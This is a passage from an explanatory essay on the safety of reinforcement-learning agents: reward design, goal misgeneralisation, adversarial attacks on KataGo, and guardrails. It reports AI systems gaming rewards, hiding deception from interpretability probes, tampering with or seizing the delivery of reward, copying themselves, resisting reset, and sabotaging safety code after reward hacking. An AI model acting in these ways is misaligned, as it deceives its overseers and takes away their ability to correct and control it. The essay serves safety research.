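Some of these repairs are much better than others. The cap reduces the gain from cheating from 5.1 points to 0.1, and a user who walked 10,000 real steps would earn the agent as much as the shaking machine does. The heart-rate condition stops the shaking machine from working, so the agent has to find a more elaborate way to cheat. For a narrow product, a designer can keep adding repairs like these until cheating is harder than coaching. This is less certain to work for an agent that is better at finding tricks than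 its designer is at foreseeing them.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes published a long objection to the proposal in April 2025, the same month it appeared. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from RL agents, so he isn't dismissing the technology. His argument rests on four premises:

1. A capable RL agent finds ways to earn reward that its designers did not foresee.
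2. A reward function is code that reads measurements, and these can always come apart from what people want.
3. Nothing else in the agent's training makes it care about people.
4. User feedback only selects among possible reward functions, and an agent can game all of them.

He concludes that such an agent would cooperate with its users until cooperation no longer benefited it, then turn against them. He also expects that switching the agent off, fixing the reward and trying again will stop working once the agent can plan around it.

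Plenty of evidence shows that agents find unforeseen ways to earn reward, but one commenter doubted that they would find the worst ones. The commenter argued that an agent whose values are still forming is too weak to force anybody to give it good feedback, so it would receive only bad feedback for trying and would learn not to. Byrnes replied that by the same logic AlphaZero would learn early that losing a queen is bad and never discover the queen sacrifice. The comparison is a little unfair, because AlphaZero can safely try sacrificing its queen in millions of practice games, while a robot among people can't experiment so freely. But an agent like Dreamer can practise inside its world model, where coercion brings bad feedback only if the model predicts that somebody will object.

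The gap between measurement and intention also affects Silver's paperclip example. If the reward falls when people show distress, the agent can raise it by making people happier or by stopping them from showing distress, for instance with drugs. Byrnes challenges anybody to write code for "support human well-being" that he can't find a way to game. However, a gap in the reward doesn't lead to disaster by itself. The shaking machine wastes a tracker and leaves the user unfit. Byrnes's more alarming examples involve agents with a lot of time and access. An agent that has five years to raise a Spanish exam result might copy itself, make or steal money, and bribe the examiner, none of which an app that can only send reminders could do.

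Byrnes thinks nothing except the reward would make the agent care, because watching people teaches it only facts. An agent that sees a nurse calm a patient learns what nurses do and how patients respond. Those facts are as useful for manipulating patients as for helping them, and only the reward determines which the agent does.

Silver and Sutton rely on feedback to correct mistakes. Byrnes pictures their design as a small learning system inside the reward function. The user presses a "good" or "bad" button, and the small system responds by changing the weights on, say, 100 measurements. If every setting of the weights produces a dangerous agent, feedback can't select a safe one. Byrnes calls the collection of settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". The fitness table shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Complaints from the user could reduce the weight on steps, but as long as it stays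 positive, 60,000 fake steps would still score higher than 9,000 real ones. At a weight of zero, the agent has no reason to encourage walking and targets sleep instead.

This is the weakest of the four premises. Byrnes says that he may have misread the design, and Silver and Sutton's network could be much more flexible than a list of weights. It receives whatever passes between the agent and the user, so it might learn to detect implausible data, such as a tracker logging 200 steps a minute while the user is answering email. Byrnes offers examples and a challenge, but no proof, to support the claim that every available reward can be gamed.

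Another weakness is that a flexible network can learn from feedback only about what users notice. Suppose the agent gets the user to wear the strap loosely, so that 9,000 steps register as 10,500. The reward rises from 1.775 to 1.925, and the user, pleased with the number, gives good feedback. Over time, feedback would remove the crude tricks but leave the subtle ones. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that the user's feedback could also be the agent's overall objective. In that case, flattering or pressuring the user into giving good feedback would directly serve that objective.

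Byrnes therefore has a strong case that the proposal doesn't achieve its goal of an AI that people can reliably steer towards any behaviour they want. His prediction of murderous agents depends on further conditions, including that the agent has wide access to the world and a long planning horizon. Ineffable's superlearner might well have both if it worked as its investors describe.

### The replies

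Sutton replied on X by the following day, and Byrnes answered in his own thread. Sutton's other public remarks are mostly about attitudes to AI. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether the threat is a property of AIs, which "don't even exist yet", or something people project onto them. Byrnes answers that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* also reasons about AIs that don't exist yet, and that it is right to do so.

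In 2023 Sutton argued that granting advanced agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he told a Shanghai conference in September 2025 that people and organisations who benefit from the fear of AI are stoking it. Even if that is true, it doesn't affect whether an agent would shake the tracker. Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton, is more cautious in IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*. He hopes that RL can lead an AI to adopt its users' values, but has no "prescription" for achieving it.

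The most detailed technical reply came from a commenter on Byrnes's post, who argued that specification gaming would make an agent useless before it became dangerous. Pure RL succeeded in chess and Go partly because it is almost impossible to fake a win. A research agent that learned to write papers that only looked good would never become a great scientist, so companies would have to solve the problem to make progress, and the solution might also help with safety.

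Byrnes thinks companies could avoid the problem without solving it. They could give the agent's owner a reward button to press only once the results were beyond doubt. An agent told to make money, for example, would get its reward after the money had been in the bank for a while and somebody had checked where it came from. The owner wouldn't need to know how to do the task, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Byrnes accepts that this fails where people can't recognise a good result, such as in AI safety research.

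Byrnes seems to be right about tasks with clear results, so commercial success would be weak evidence that an agent is safe. A company could sell a profitable agent that behaves well only because its owner controls the button. The commenter's argument is stronger for science, where a mistake can go unnoticed for years.

### Rewards that look inside the agent

In December 2025 Byrnes called for a research field devoted to designing rewards, and gave a simple example of why it is hard. A penalty for lying sounds like a good idea, but the program can only apply it when it detects a lie, so in practice it is a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an honest report earns 3 points, a lie earns 5, and getting caught costs 10. If p is the probability of detection, a lie earns on average

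5 − 10p

which is more than 3 whenever p is below 0.2. The designer can make lying unprofitable by checking reports more thoroughly, but the agent can make it profitable again by lying more carefully, and training would reinforce careful lies.

His companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), calls such rewards "behaviorist" because they depend only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the world. The alternative is a reward that also depends on what happens inside the agent. Byrnes bases the idea on people, who can feel bad about a distant friend's suffering just because they believe it is happening. In his view, the brain's reward system responds to the belief itself. If so, it can penalise some thoughts and plans that nobody else will ever discover.

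The post also considers stopping updates to the agent's value function before it learns every loophole in the reward. An agent that never found out how much reward the shaking machine gives would continue to value real walking. But it would also stop learning from the reward in situations where the reward was right, and Byrnes says he has no good solution to this problem.

A reward based on the internal activity of an AI system's network requires a tool to read that activity. One such tool is a probe, a small program that estimates, for example, whether the system is planning to deceive. A well-known objection to using probes in training is that a network penalised whenever the probe flags deception may learn to deceive in a form that the probe misses. People would then also lose the probe as a monitor.

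*In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that a different design could avoid the most direct form of this problem. In the brain, beliefs and desires are separate and are learned in different ways. If the probe reads the beliefs, and the resulting reward changes only the desires, training doesn't directly push the beliefs into a form the probe can't read.

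Some agent-first systems already have a separation like this. Dreamer 4's world model stays fixed while RL trains the policy, so a probe on the world model would continue to read the same network. MuZero's networks all train together, so a penalty from a probe could change the states that the probe reads. Having a separate world model may be an advantage over LLMs, in which the same weights hold the knowledge and produce the behaviour.

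Byrnes later added a correction, dated 13 February, which weakens the argument. An agent may already be able to form two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. If it happens to carry out the second plan and goes undetected, RL will make that plan more likely in future. The separation therefore stops the reward from directly creating such a plan, but not from strengthening one that already exists.

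*Features as Rewards*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that using probes on an LLM's internal activity as the reward in RL reduced the model's false statements without unwanted side effects. The probes also still worked as monitors after training, which is encouraging because the standard objection to this method predicts that they would fail. But making up facts doesn't necessarily involve evading the probes, so deception would be a harder test.

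### Interfering with the delivery of reward

The shaking machine exploits what the reward measures without changing the reward function. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces or delivers the reward, for example by rewriting the formula or seizing the reward button. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would probably do this even if people judged its work perfectly.

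A hospital manager might watch the delivery robot all day and in the evening type a fair score between 0 and 1 into a terminal, which sends it to the robot. Everything the robot has experienced then fits both the hypothesis that its reward depends on how good the deliveries were and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the terminal sends. The two hypotheses make different predictions only if somebody interferes with the terminal, and in that case the robot still receives whatever number the terminal sends, as the second hypothesis predicts. As Cohen and colleagues note, no observation can therefore refute the second hypothesis.

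The robot could settle the matter with an experiment. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 a day for 1,000 days, or 800 in total. A forged score is worth 1 if the hypothesis about the terminal is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the robot gives that hypothesis a probability of q. If it forges a score on the first day, and continues only if this works, it can expect

1,000q + 799.2 × (1 − q)

This is more than 800 whenever q is above about 0.4%, so even a slight suspicion makes the experiment worthwhile. Once the robot has succeeded, it has a reason to stop anyone from resetting the terminal, and more resources always make its control a little more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the end point, where the agent outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food.

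The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent has to be about as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses and able to plan experiments like the one above. It can't start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and it has to lose little by running the experiment. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* discusses two more assumptions. The agent needs a wide enough range of actions to make interference possible, and it has to be able to beat the people who try to stop it. AlphaZero fails the condition on actions because it can only choose legal moves, but a robot with arms and a network connection might meet it.

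The weakest assumption, at least for some designs, is that the agent considers the terminal at all when it decides what to do. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* includes the objection "Is reward really the optimisation target?" RL strengthens the behaviour that came before a reward. If a robot with only a policy has never touched the terminal, training has had no such behaviour to strengthen, and the robot may never take the terminal into account.

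In the comments on his April post, Byrnes says he expects an agent rewarded through a button to value presses of the button. It could know all about the wire behind the wall and still not want to short-circuit it, just as a person can understand how cocaine works without wanting any. The agent would judge the plan using the value function it had before its first try. The other commenter found this fragile, because a slightly smarter agent might look one step further along the chain from button to reward. Even if Byrnes is right, an agent that values button presses would still have a reason to seize the button.

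The assumption is more plausible for agents that search. If a system like MuZero had learned that the terminal determines the score, it would rate a plan to forge scores highly before ever trying one. A planner that works towards a photograph, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, has a similar problem, because holding a print of that photograph in front of the camera would in principle count as success.

*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues) examines when an RL agent has reason to tamper with its reward. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes one remedy, in which the agent scores each possible future with its current reward function, even if that future includes a change to the function.

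If the fitness agent could rewrite its formula to return 100 every day, and judged that plan by the new formula, it would expect 100 a day. The present formula gives only 0.875 for a user who stops walking and sleeps 7 hours, compared with 1.775 for honest coaching, so an agent that judges plans by the present formula has no reason to rewrite it. This remedy doesn't stop the agent from choosing the shaking machine, because the present formula gives that plan 6.875.

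Cohen and colleagues discuss other remedies and their concerns about each. Developers could give the agent a short planning horizon, make it averse to risk, or have it infer people's goals from their behaviour. They could also use quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the better actions a person might take instead of choosing the single best action. Another option is to have the agent imitate people, which is close to what an LLM does in pretraining.

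### Human text as a source of acceptable behaviour

According to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), only two explanations work in practice when an AI system does something impressive. Either the system searched for actions that lead to a result it is after, or it copied what a skilled person would do. A system that copies people picks up their scruples along with their skills. The paper argues that reinforcement learning and planning instead produce ruthless behaviour by default, because their purpose is to maximise an objective by any available means.

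Pretraining teaches a language model to imitate the text it sees, so if people write "thank you" at a certain point, the model learns to write it there too. A reinforcement learning agent that sees somebody queue for ice cream learns only that queuing leads to ice cream. It will join the queue if it has a use for ice cream and hasn't found a quicker way to get it. Most people also want to fit in with others, which Byrnes attributes to rewards built into the brain. Nobody yet knows how to write those rewards as code.

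If this is right, politeness is weaker evidence of future behaviour in an RL agent than in an LLM. A polite LLM is probably reproducing how people normally behave, which gives some reason to expect it to stay polite. An RL agent that is polite in a test may be polite only because politeness earns reward there.

Training on human ratings provides some evidence for the contrast. Developers often train an LLM against a second network that predicts how people would rate its answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. According to Byrnes, if they remove the penalty and optimise hard, the model finds strings that the second network mistakenly rates highly, such as "bean" repeated over and over. By keeping the output close to human text, the penalty had prevented the model from exploiting these errors in the reward.

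RL can erode this protection. A commenter on Byrnes's April post pointed to dishonest behaviour by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, two LLMs from early 2025 trained with a lot of RL. Byrnes called this a minor problem that companies would soon correct with ordinary methods.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a more worrying result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Researchers gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by RL on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do harmful things it had never been rewarded for, including sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

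This experiment supports both sides of the argument. It shows that training on human text doesn't keep an LLM from misbehaving once RL rewards cheating. But the effect of a simple change in instructions suggests that cheating led to other harmful behavior through associations learned from human text, in which people who cheat often do other bad things too. An agent that had never learned from text would lack those associations, so it might be less likely to go from cheating to sabotage. But it might also exploit its reward more readily than an LLM, because it has no habit of honesty.

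Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems trained to score well could end up taking control from people. His warning applies to LLMs as well as agent-first systems.

Byrnes expects the difference between the two kinds of system to shrink. He thinks that LLMs owe almost all their ability to imitation, and that they will either remain limited by human data or come to rely on pursuing outcomes and become ruthless too. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are evidence against the idea that systems built on human text will stay close to what people already know, but they don't settle whether such systems will become ruthless. One commenter suggested that a model trained to imitate people might keep roughly human goals while RL makes it better at achieving them. Byrnes doubts that this would last, because if the system kept learning for centuries,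 what it had learned from people would gradually disappear.

The agent-first companies could reintroduce human text through the reward. LLM developers already have one model grade another against written principles, and Silver and Sutton's reward network could include such a grader. The agent would still learn everything from its own experience, but a grader trained on human text would score its actions by human standards. Sedating the user for 14 hours would presumably get a very low score. However, the grader would have the same weakness as the network that could be exploited with "bean", and an agent trained from random settings has no pretrained model to stay close to.

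## How well behaviour can be predicted in new situations

Even a reward that nobody can game doesn't determine what an agent will do in situations outside its training. People may want to predict the result the agent will produce, or the actions it will take along the way.

### Predicting the winner and predicting the move

After AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol, an observer could reasonably have predicted that it would win the second, but almost nobody would have predicted its 37th move in that game. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had already beaten 5–0, told Google Arts & Culture that no experienced player would have chosen it. AlphaGo won the game, and the match 4–1.

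People can sometimes predict that an agent will succeed without being able to predict its actions. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. Yet the stronger the program, the more confident that player can be of losing. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* takes its title from the name for this combination.

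Knowing a program's design and training data is not enough to predict its behaviour. Engineers can run the program to see what it does, but they need an exact copy of the trained program. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that a second AlphaGo, trained on the same human games, might never have found the move. The program must have learned the move's value during self-play, and chance partly decides which moves self-play explores.

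The result of a game can also be hard to predict. Lee won the fourth game with a 1-in-10,000 move of his own. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, a free program that learns much as AlphaZero does and is far stronger than AlphaGo was. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, then won the other two. KataGo would have been an overwhelming favourite on even terms, but the handicap and time limits made the result uncertain.

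In Go, everybody at least knows which result the program is working towards. With other agents, people can be wrong about that as well.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and dodges enemies. It earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. They trained it with PPO, the algorithm used for the robot ant, for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

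In the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often the agent got the coin. The agent got it in 59.13% of levels, but a program that pressed the three rightward controls at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from avoiding monsters and lava. The agent was already very good at something other than collecting coins, so its score doesn't show that it needed more practice.

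Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so nobody could have predicted the choice from the reward. Another agent earned points for opening chests, which needed keys, and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

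An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that has lost its way. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues compare how well two kinds of explanation fit the agent's path, one in which it was heading for some goal and one in which it was following a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid, their method gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking to a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and then got lost. The calculation has to consider every possible goal, so it soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

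### Why the reward was not at fault

The agent scored badly in the test, although the coin was worth 10 points, as in training. It failed because an agent trying to reach the wall would have done as well in the training levels as one trying to reach the coin. Unlike in specification gaming, the designer had no faulty reward to correct.

A simplified value function shows how this happens. Suppose it rates each position as

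V = a × coin + b × wall

where "coin" is 1 if the agent is at the coin and 0 otherwise, and "wall" is the same for the end wall. During training both are always 1 at the same moment, when the agent earns 10 points. Any weights a and b that add up to 10 therefore fit the training perfectly.

| Learned weights | Training: coin beside the wall | Test: at the coin, far from the wall | Test: at the wall, no coin |
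|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| a = 5, b = 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| a = 0, b = 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The last row is closest to what Langosco and colleagues found when they compared the real value function's output on 950 images. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and having a coin in the image made no discernible difference. They expect agents to learn whichever stand-in for the goal is simplest or gives the most frequent feedback.

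The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The value function gave its highest rating just before the wall, so an engineer who had examined it would have expected the agent to stop there. Instead, the policy made the agent run through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The policy and the value function had learned different goals, both wrong, and the value function gave the wrong prediction even though it was the better documented of the two.

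An agent that plans ahead relies more directly on its value function. In his objection to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes points out that such an agent judges a new plan by its value function, because the reward arrives only after the agent has carried out the plan. The reward can then correct the value function for next time, but that is too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer. His harmless examples of a value function disagreeing with the reward include people with alcohol addiction who take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Their value function rates drinking badly although the brain's reward scores it highly, so they in effect change the reward to match. That is sensible for the person, but a designer would find it very hard to predict an agent that did the same.

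More varied training can help a lot. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Variation helped less in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large area.

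These repairs were easy because the researchers already knew which two things to separate. A hospital robot might learn to deliver medicine to the nurse, to whoever is standing at the desk, or to anybody in a blue uniform. Its designers would have to think of each of these possibilities and include cases where they differ.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used the Go program KataGo to test whether agents much stronger than CoinRun's have fewer of these gaps. They trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it could not see the network's weights and could only make legal moves in the games.

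The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played from its network alone, without search. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this trick completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the rule in place, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. This adversary found a different weakness, which KataGo also had without the rule.

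The second adversary lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds it and captures all of it. KataGo could usually have saved the stones, but it doesn't detect the danger. It typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often until one move before the capture. The table shows how often the adversary beat the ordinary version of KataGo. A visit is one pass of the search.

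| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. More search helps KataGo against this opponent, but no practical amount would make it safe.

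The adversary that beats KataGo plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. A ranking of players by strength can't represent these results, because KataGo beats those same amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from the game records and used it without computer help to win over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. Other people have since used the method against several leading programs.

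羊城晚报's report on Shin's match describes a habit that makes such failures harder to notice. When a program leaves a weak group of stones undefended, human opponents take it almost for granted that it has a reply ready. They are usually right, but in the ring attack, KataGo leaves the group undefended because its evaluation of the group is wrong. People learned from move 37 to give strange moves the benefit of the doubt, and an observer who always does so will overlook real blunders.

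### How the defences fared

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three further defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on many more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new trick and KataGo learned to resist it. KataGo's usual network builds up its view of the board from small patches, which might have caused the weakness, so they also trained a new Go program that used a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs. The table shows the results of newly trained attackers, including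 one result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
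| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid it. The other attacks are all variations on the ring. A person who has learned to defend against one variation can defend against the rest with little extra effort, but KataGo seems to learn each one separately.

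The defences did generally force attackers to use more computing power, and the separate attacker in the table almost stopped winning once KataGo searched eight times as much. Defending against any one known attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, if researchers can find attacks with less computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate method, MADRID, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly and does not need to train an attacker first.

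Later networks may resist the ring attack better, though the evidence is thin. *ResTNet* (2024), which mixes transformer layers with the usual kind, reports that the attack's average success rate fell significantly from about 70%. According to Tseng and colleagues, it was still vulnerable to some known ring positions. In 2026 KataGo moved to a transformer design, and AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, says the new networks misread complicated fights less often. That is an improvement in ordinary play, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to the ring attack, so the new networks need their own test against a new attacker.

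### Strategies without a human precedent

LLMs also fail badly on inputs designed to trip them up, but people can guess where their weaknesses are more easily than they can with agent-first systems. Readers have a lifetime's experience of text by other people, so they notice when a letter of complaint turns into a threat. Hardly anybody has comparable expectations about a strategy that a program found by playing itself. Tseng and colleagues note that beginners can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, so the task's difficulty for people didn't predict its difficulty for KataGo.

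A person who picks up the game CoinRun assumes that the coin is the prize, because people design games that way. An LLM that has learned from text about games would probably assume so too. But the agent had only the screen and the reward, and the reward was as consistent with reaching the wall as with getting the coin. Knowing human conventions can mislead a person or an LLM if a designer wants something unconventional.

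A system trained on human data can still surprise people, as AlphaGo did with move 37 after learning from human games. But those games also let AlphaGo estimate how unlikely a person was to choose that move. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, has no such estimate. Designers of an agent trained without human data could train a separate network to predict what people would do, and use it to flag actions a person would be unlikely to take. The network would flag brilliant moves as well as mistakes, so someone would still have to tell them apart.

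The transformer experiment made the type of network a less likely explanation for KataGo's weakness, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, a cause specific to this family of designs. An agent that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may learn a way of judging positions that its games give it no reason to change. If Ineffable trains its agent by self-play, the agent could have the same problem. AMI's planners would be less exposed because they learn mostly from video. Training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, may help, but it takes more computation.

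The attackers in these experiments also practised on a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, an advantage they might not have against Oak Lab's agents. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while attackers are still looking for a weakness, though this would bring back the testing problems of continual learning.

Go is in some ways an easy case for the defender. The program is far better than any person, the attacker has few options, and resisting an attack never conflicts with playing well. If robustness is hard in Go, it will probably be harder in a hospital. However, the ring attack needed a copy of KataGo and a lot of computing power, and Wang and colleagues believe that nobody had exploited the weakness in the years of public use before their work. CoinRun is the more worrying result for a controller that no one is trying to trick, because only the position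 of a coin changed.

### Does planning make an agent easier to predict?

LeCun's argument for systems that are safe by design implies that a planner should be easier to predict than a trained policy. That is true when people know the objective and have an accurate model. They can work out the heating controller's cheapest plan by hand, even from a starting temperature that never came up in testing.

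The same would be true of a planner for CoinRun that had the exact rules of the game and a written reward of 10 for the coin. If it could look far enough ahead, it would go to the coin wherever the designers put it, because the reward doesn't depend on the wall.

Now suppose the planner can look only 20 steps ahead, the coin is 50 steps away and the wall is 200 steps away. No plan reaches either, so every plan earns a reward of 0, and the planner has to choose between plans using a learned value function. If that function rates positions by how close they are to the wall, the planner heads for the wall. It picks up the coin only if its route happens to pass within 20 steps of it. The written objective is still correct, but for most of the journey it doesn't affect what the planner does.

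In KataGo, errors in the learned value function can cause serious mistakes even though the search uses the exact rules of Go. The network evaluates the positions where the search stops. If it wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe in all of them, searching more positions repeats the error until the search reaches the capture itself.

When an agent plans with a learned world model, its actions can be easier to predict than their results. If somebody opens a window and a heating controller's model doesn't allow for it, an engineer with a copy of the controller can still calculate that it will switch the heater on, but not how warm the room will get. In chess, by contrast, people can predict the result but not the moves. Model exploitation, in which the agent chooses actions that look good only because of errors in its model, makes the result even harder to predict.

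The objective can be partly learned even when a person sets the goal. With V-JEPA 2-AC, the person chooses a goal photograph, but the learned encoder determines which scenes count as close to it. An engineer has to run the encoder to find out whether a cup of the wrong colour would score better than a cup in the wrong place.

Engineers would at least be able to read the cost functions written into AMI's proposed design and see what its planner is meant to minimise. If they ran a copy of Oak Lab's agent to predict its next action, they would need a new copy each time the original learned something.

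## Constraints, safety filters and short planning horizons

Engineers who can specify a planner's objective can also specify what its plans must avoid. LeCun bases his safety case for planning on this. An LLM behaves well because it learned to in training, whereas a planner would check each plan against fixed limits before acting.

### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, divides the planner's cost into two parts. The task cost T measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. The guardrail cost G rises when a predicted state is unsafe, and the agent has no way to alter it. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

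J = T(ŝ_H) + G(ŝ₁) + G(ŝ₂) + ... + G(ŝ_H).

The guardrail applies to every state along the way. V-JEPA 2-AC had only the first term, so a movement that swung the robot arm past somebody's face would have scored as well as a careful one that ended in the same place. In LeCun's proposal for hierarchical planning, each level has its own guardrails, so one level could forbid a destination and another could forbid a violent movement. The slides conclude that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction".

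Planning has the advantage that engineers can change what a robot avoids without retraining it. If a hospital closes a corridor because of a chemical spill, they can add a penalty for entering it, and a planning robot will avoid the corridor from its next plan onwards, even if no corridor was ever closed in training. A robot with only a policy would probably need retraining, and what it learned might not carry over to the next spill.

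Model exploitation can still defeat a guardrail. Suppose the robot compares 1,000 routes, and 500 of them are shortcuts on which it would hit somebody. The world model predicts the collision in 98% of those, so the guardrail removes 490. The other ten shortcuts look both safe and fast, so the planner picks one, and the robot hits somebody even though the model was wrong about only ten of the 1,000 routes. LeCun's slides list "planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve.

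AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" as one of four properties of the systems it is building, but it doesn't say on its website what the guardrails will measure or how the planner will apply them. Its phrase "subject to safety guardrails" suggests a limit that no plan may cross, whereas the formula in LeCun's slides adds the guardrail to the other costs, which could let the planner cross that limit if doing so lowers the other costs enough.

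### Penalties, budgets and worst cases

Constrained RL keeps the cost of harm separate from the reward. The designer sets a budget d, and training looks for a policy that will

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is the total reward in one episode, C is the total cost, and E means the average over many episodes. For a delivery robot, an episode could be one delivery, and a collision could cost 1. With d = 0.01, the robot may then have a collision in 1 delivery out of 100. At 200 deliveries a day, that is two collisions a day. To allow only one in ten years, the designer would have to set d to about 0.0000014.

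The average also treats different harms as interchangeable. A robot that scrapes the wall on every trip, at a cost of 0.01 each time, uses as much of the budget as one that never touches the wall but runs into a patient once every hundred trips, at a cost of 1.

Other kinds of limit fail in other ways. Suppose the robot has three options for a delivery:

| Route | Reward | Chance of a collision |
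|---|---|---|
| Detour | 8 | 0 |
| Main corridor, slowly | 10 | 0.5% |
| Main corridor, fast | 12 | 3% |

The route it takes depends on how the designer expresses the limit.

| Limit | Route taken | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 per collision | Slow | 0.5% |
| Average cost of at most 0.01 | Slow on four trips in five, fast on the fifth | 1% |
| No collision in the most likely future | Fast | 3% |
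| No collision in any future the model considers possible | Detour | 0 |

The penalty can stop working when the task becomes more valuable. If the hospital doubles the reward for every route, the fast route scores 24 − 3 = 21 and the slow route scores 20 − 0.5 = 19.5, so the robot chooses the fast one. The agent in LeCun's formula can't alter the guardrail, but it can still violate it for a valuable enough task. The formula therefore has the same weakness unless the guardrail cost is too large for any task to outweigh.

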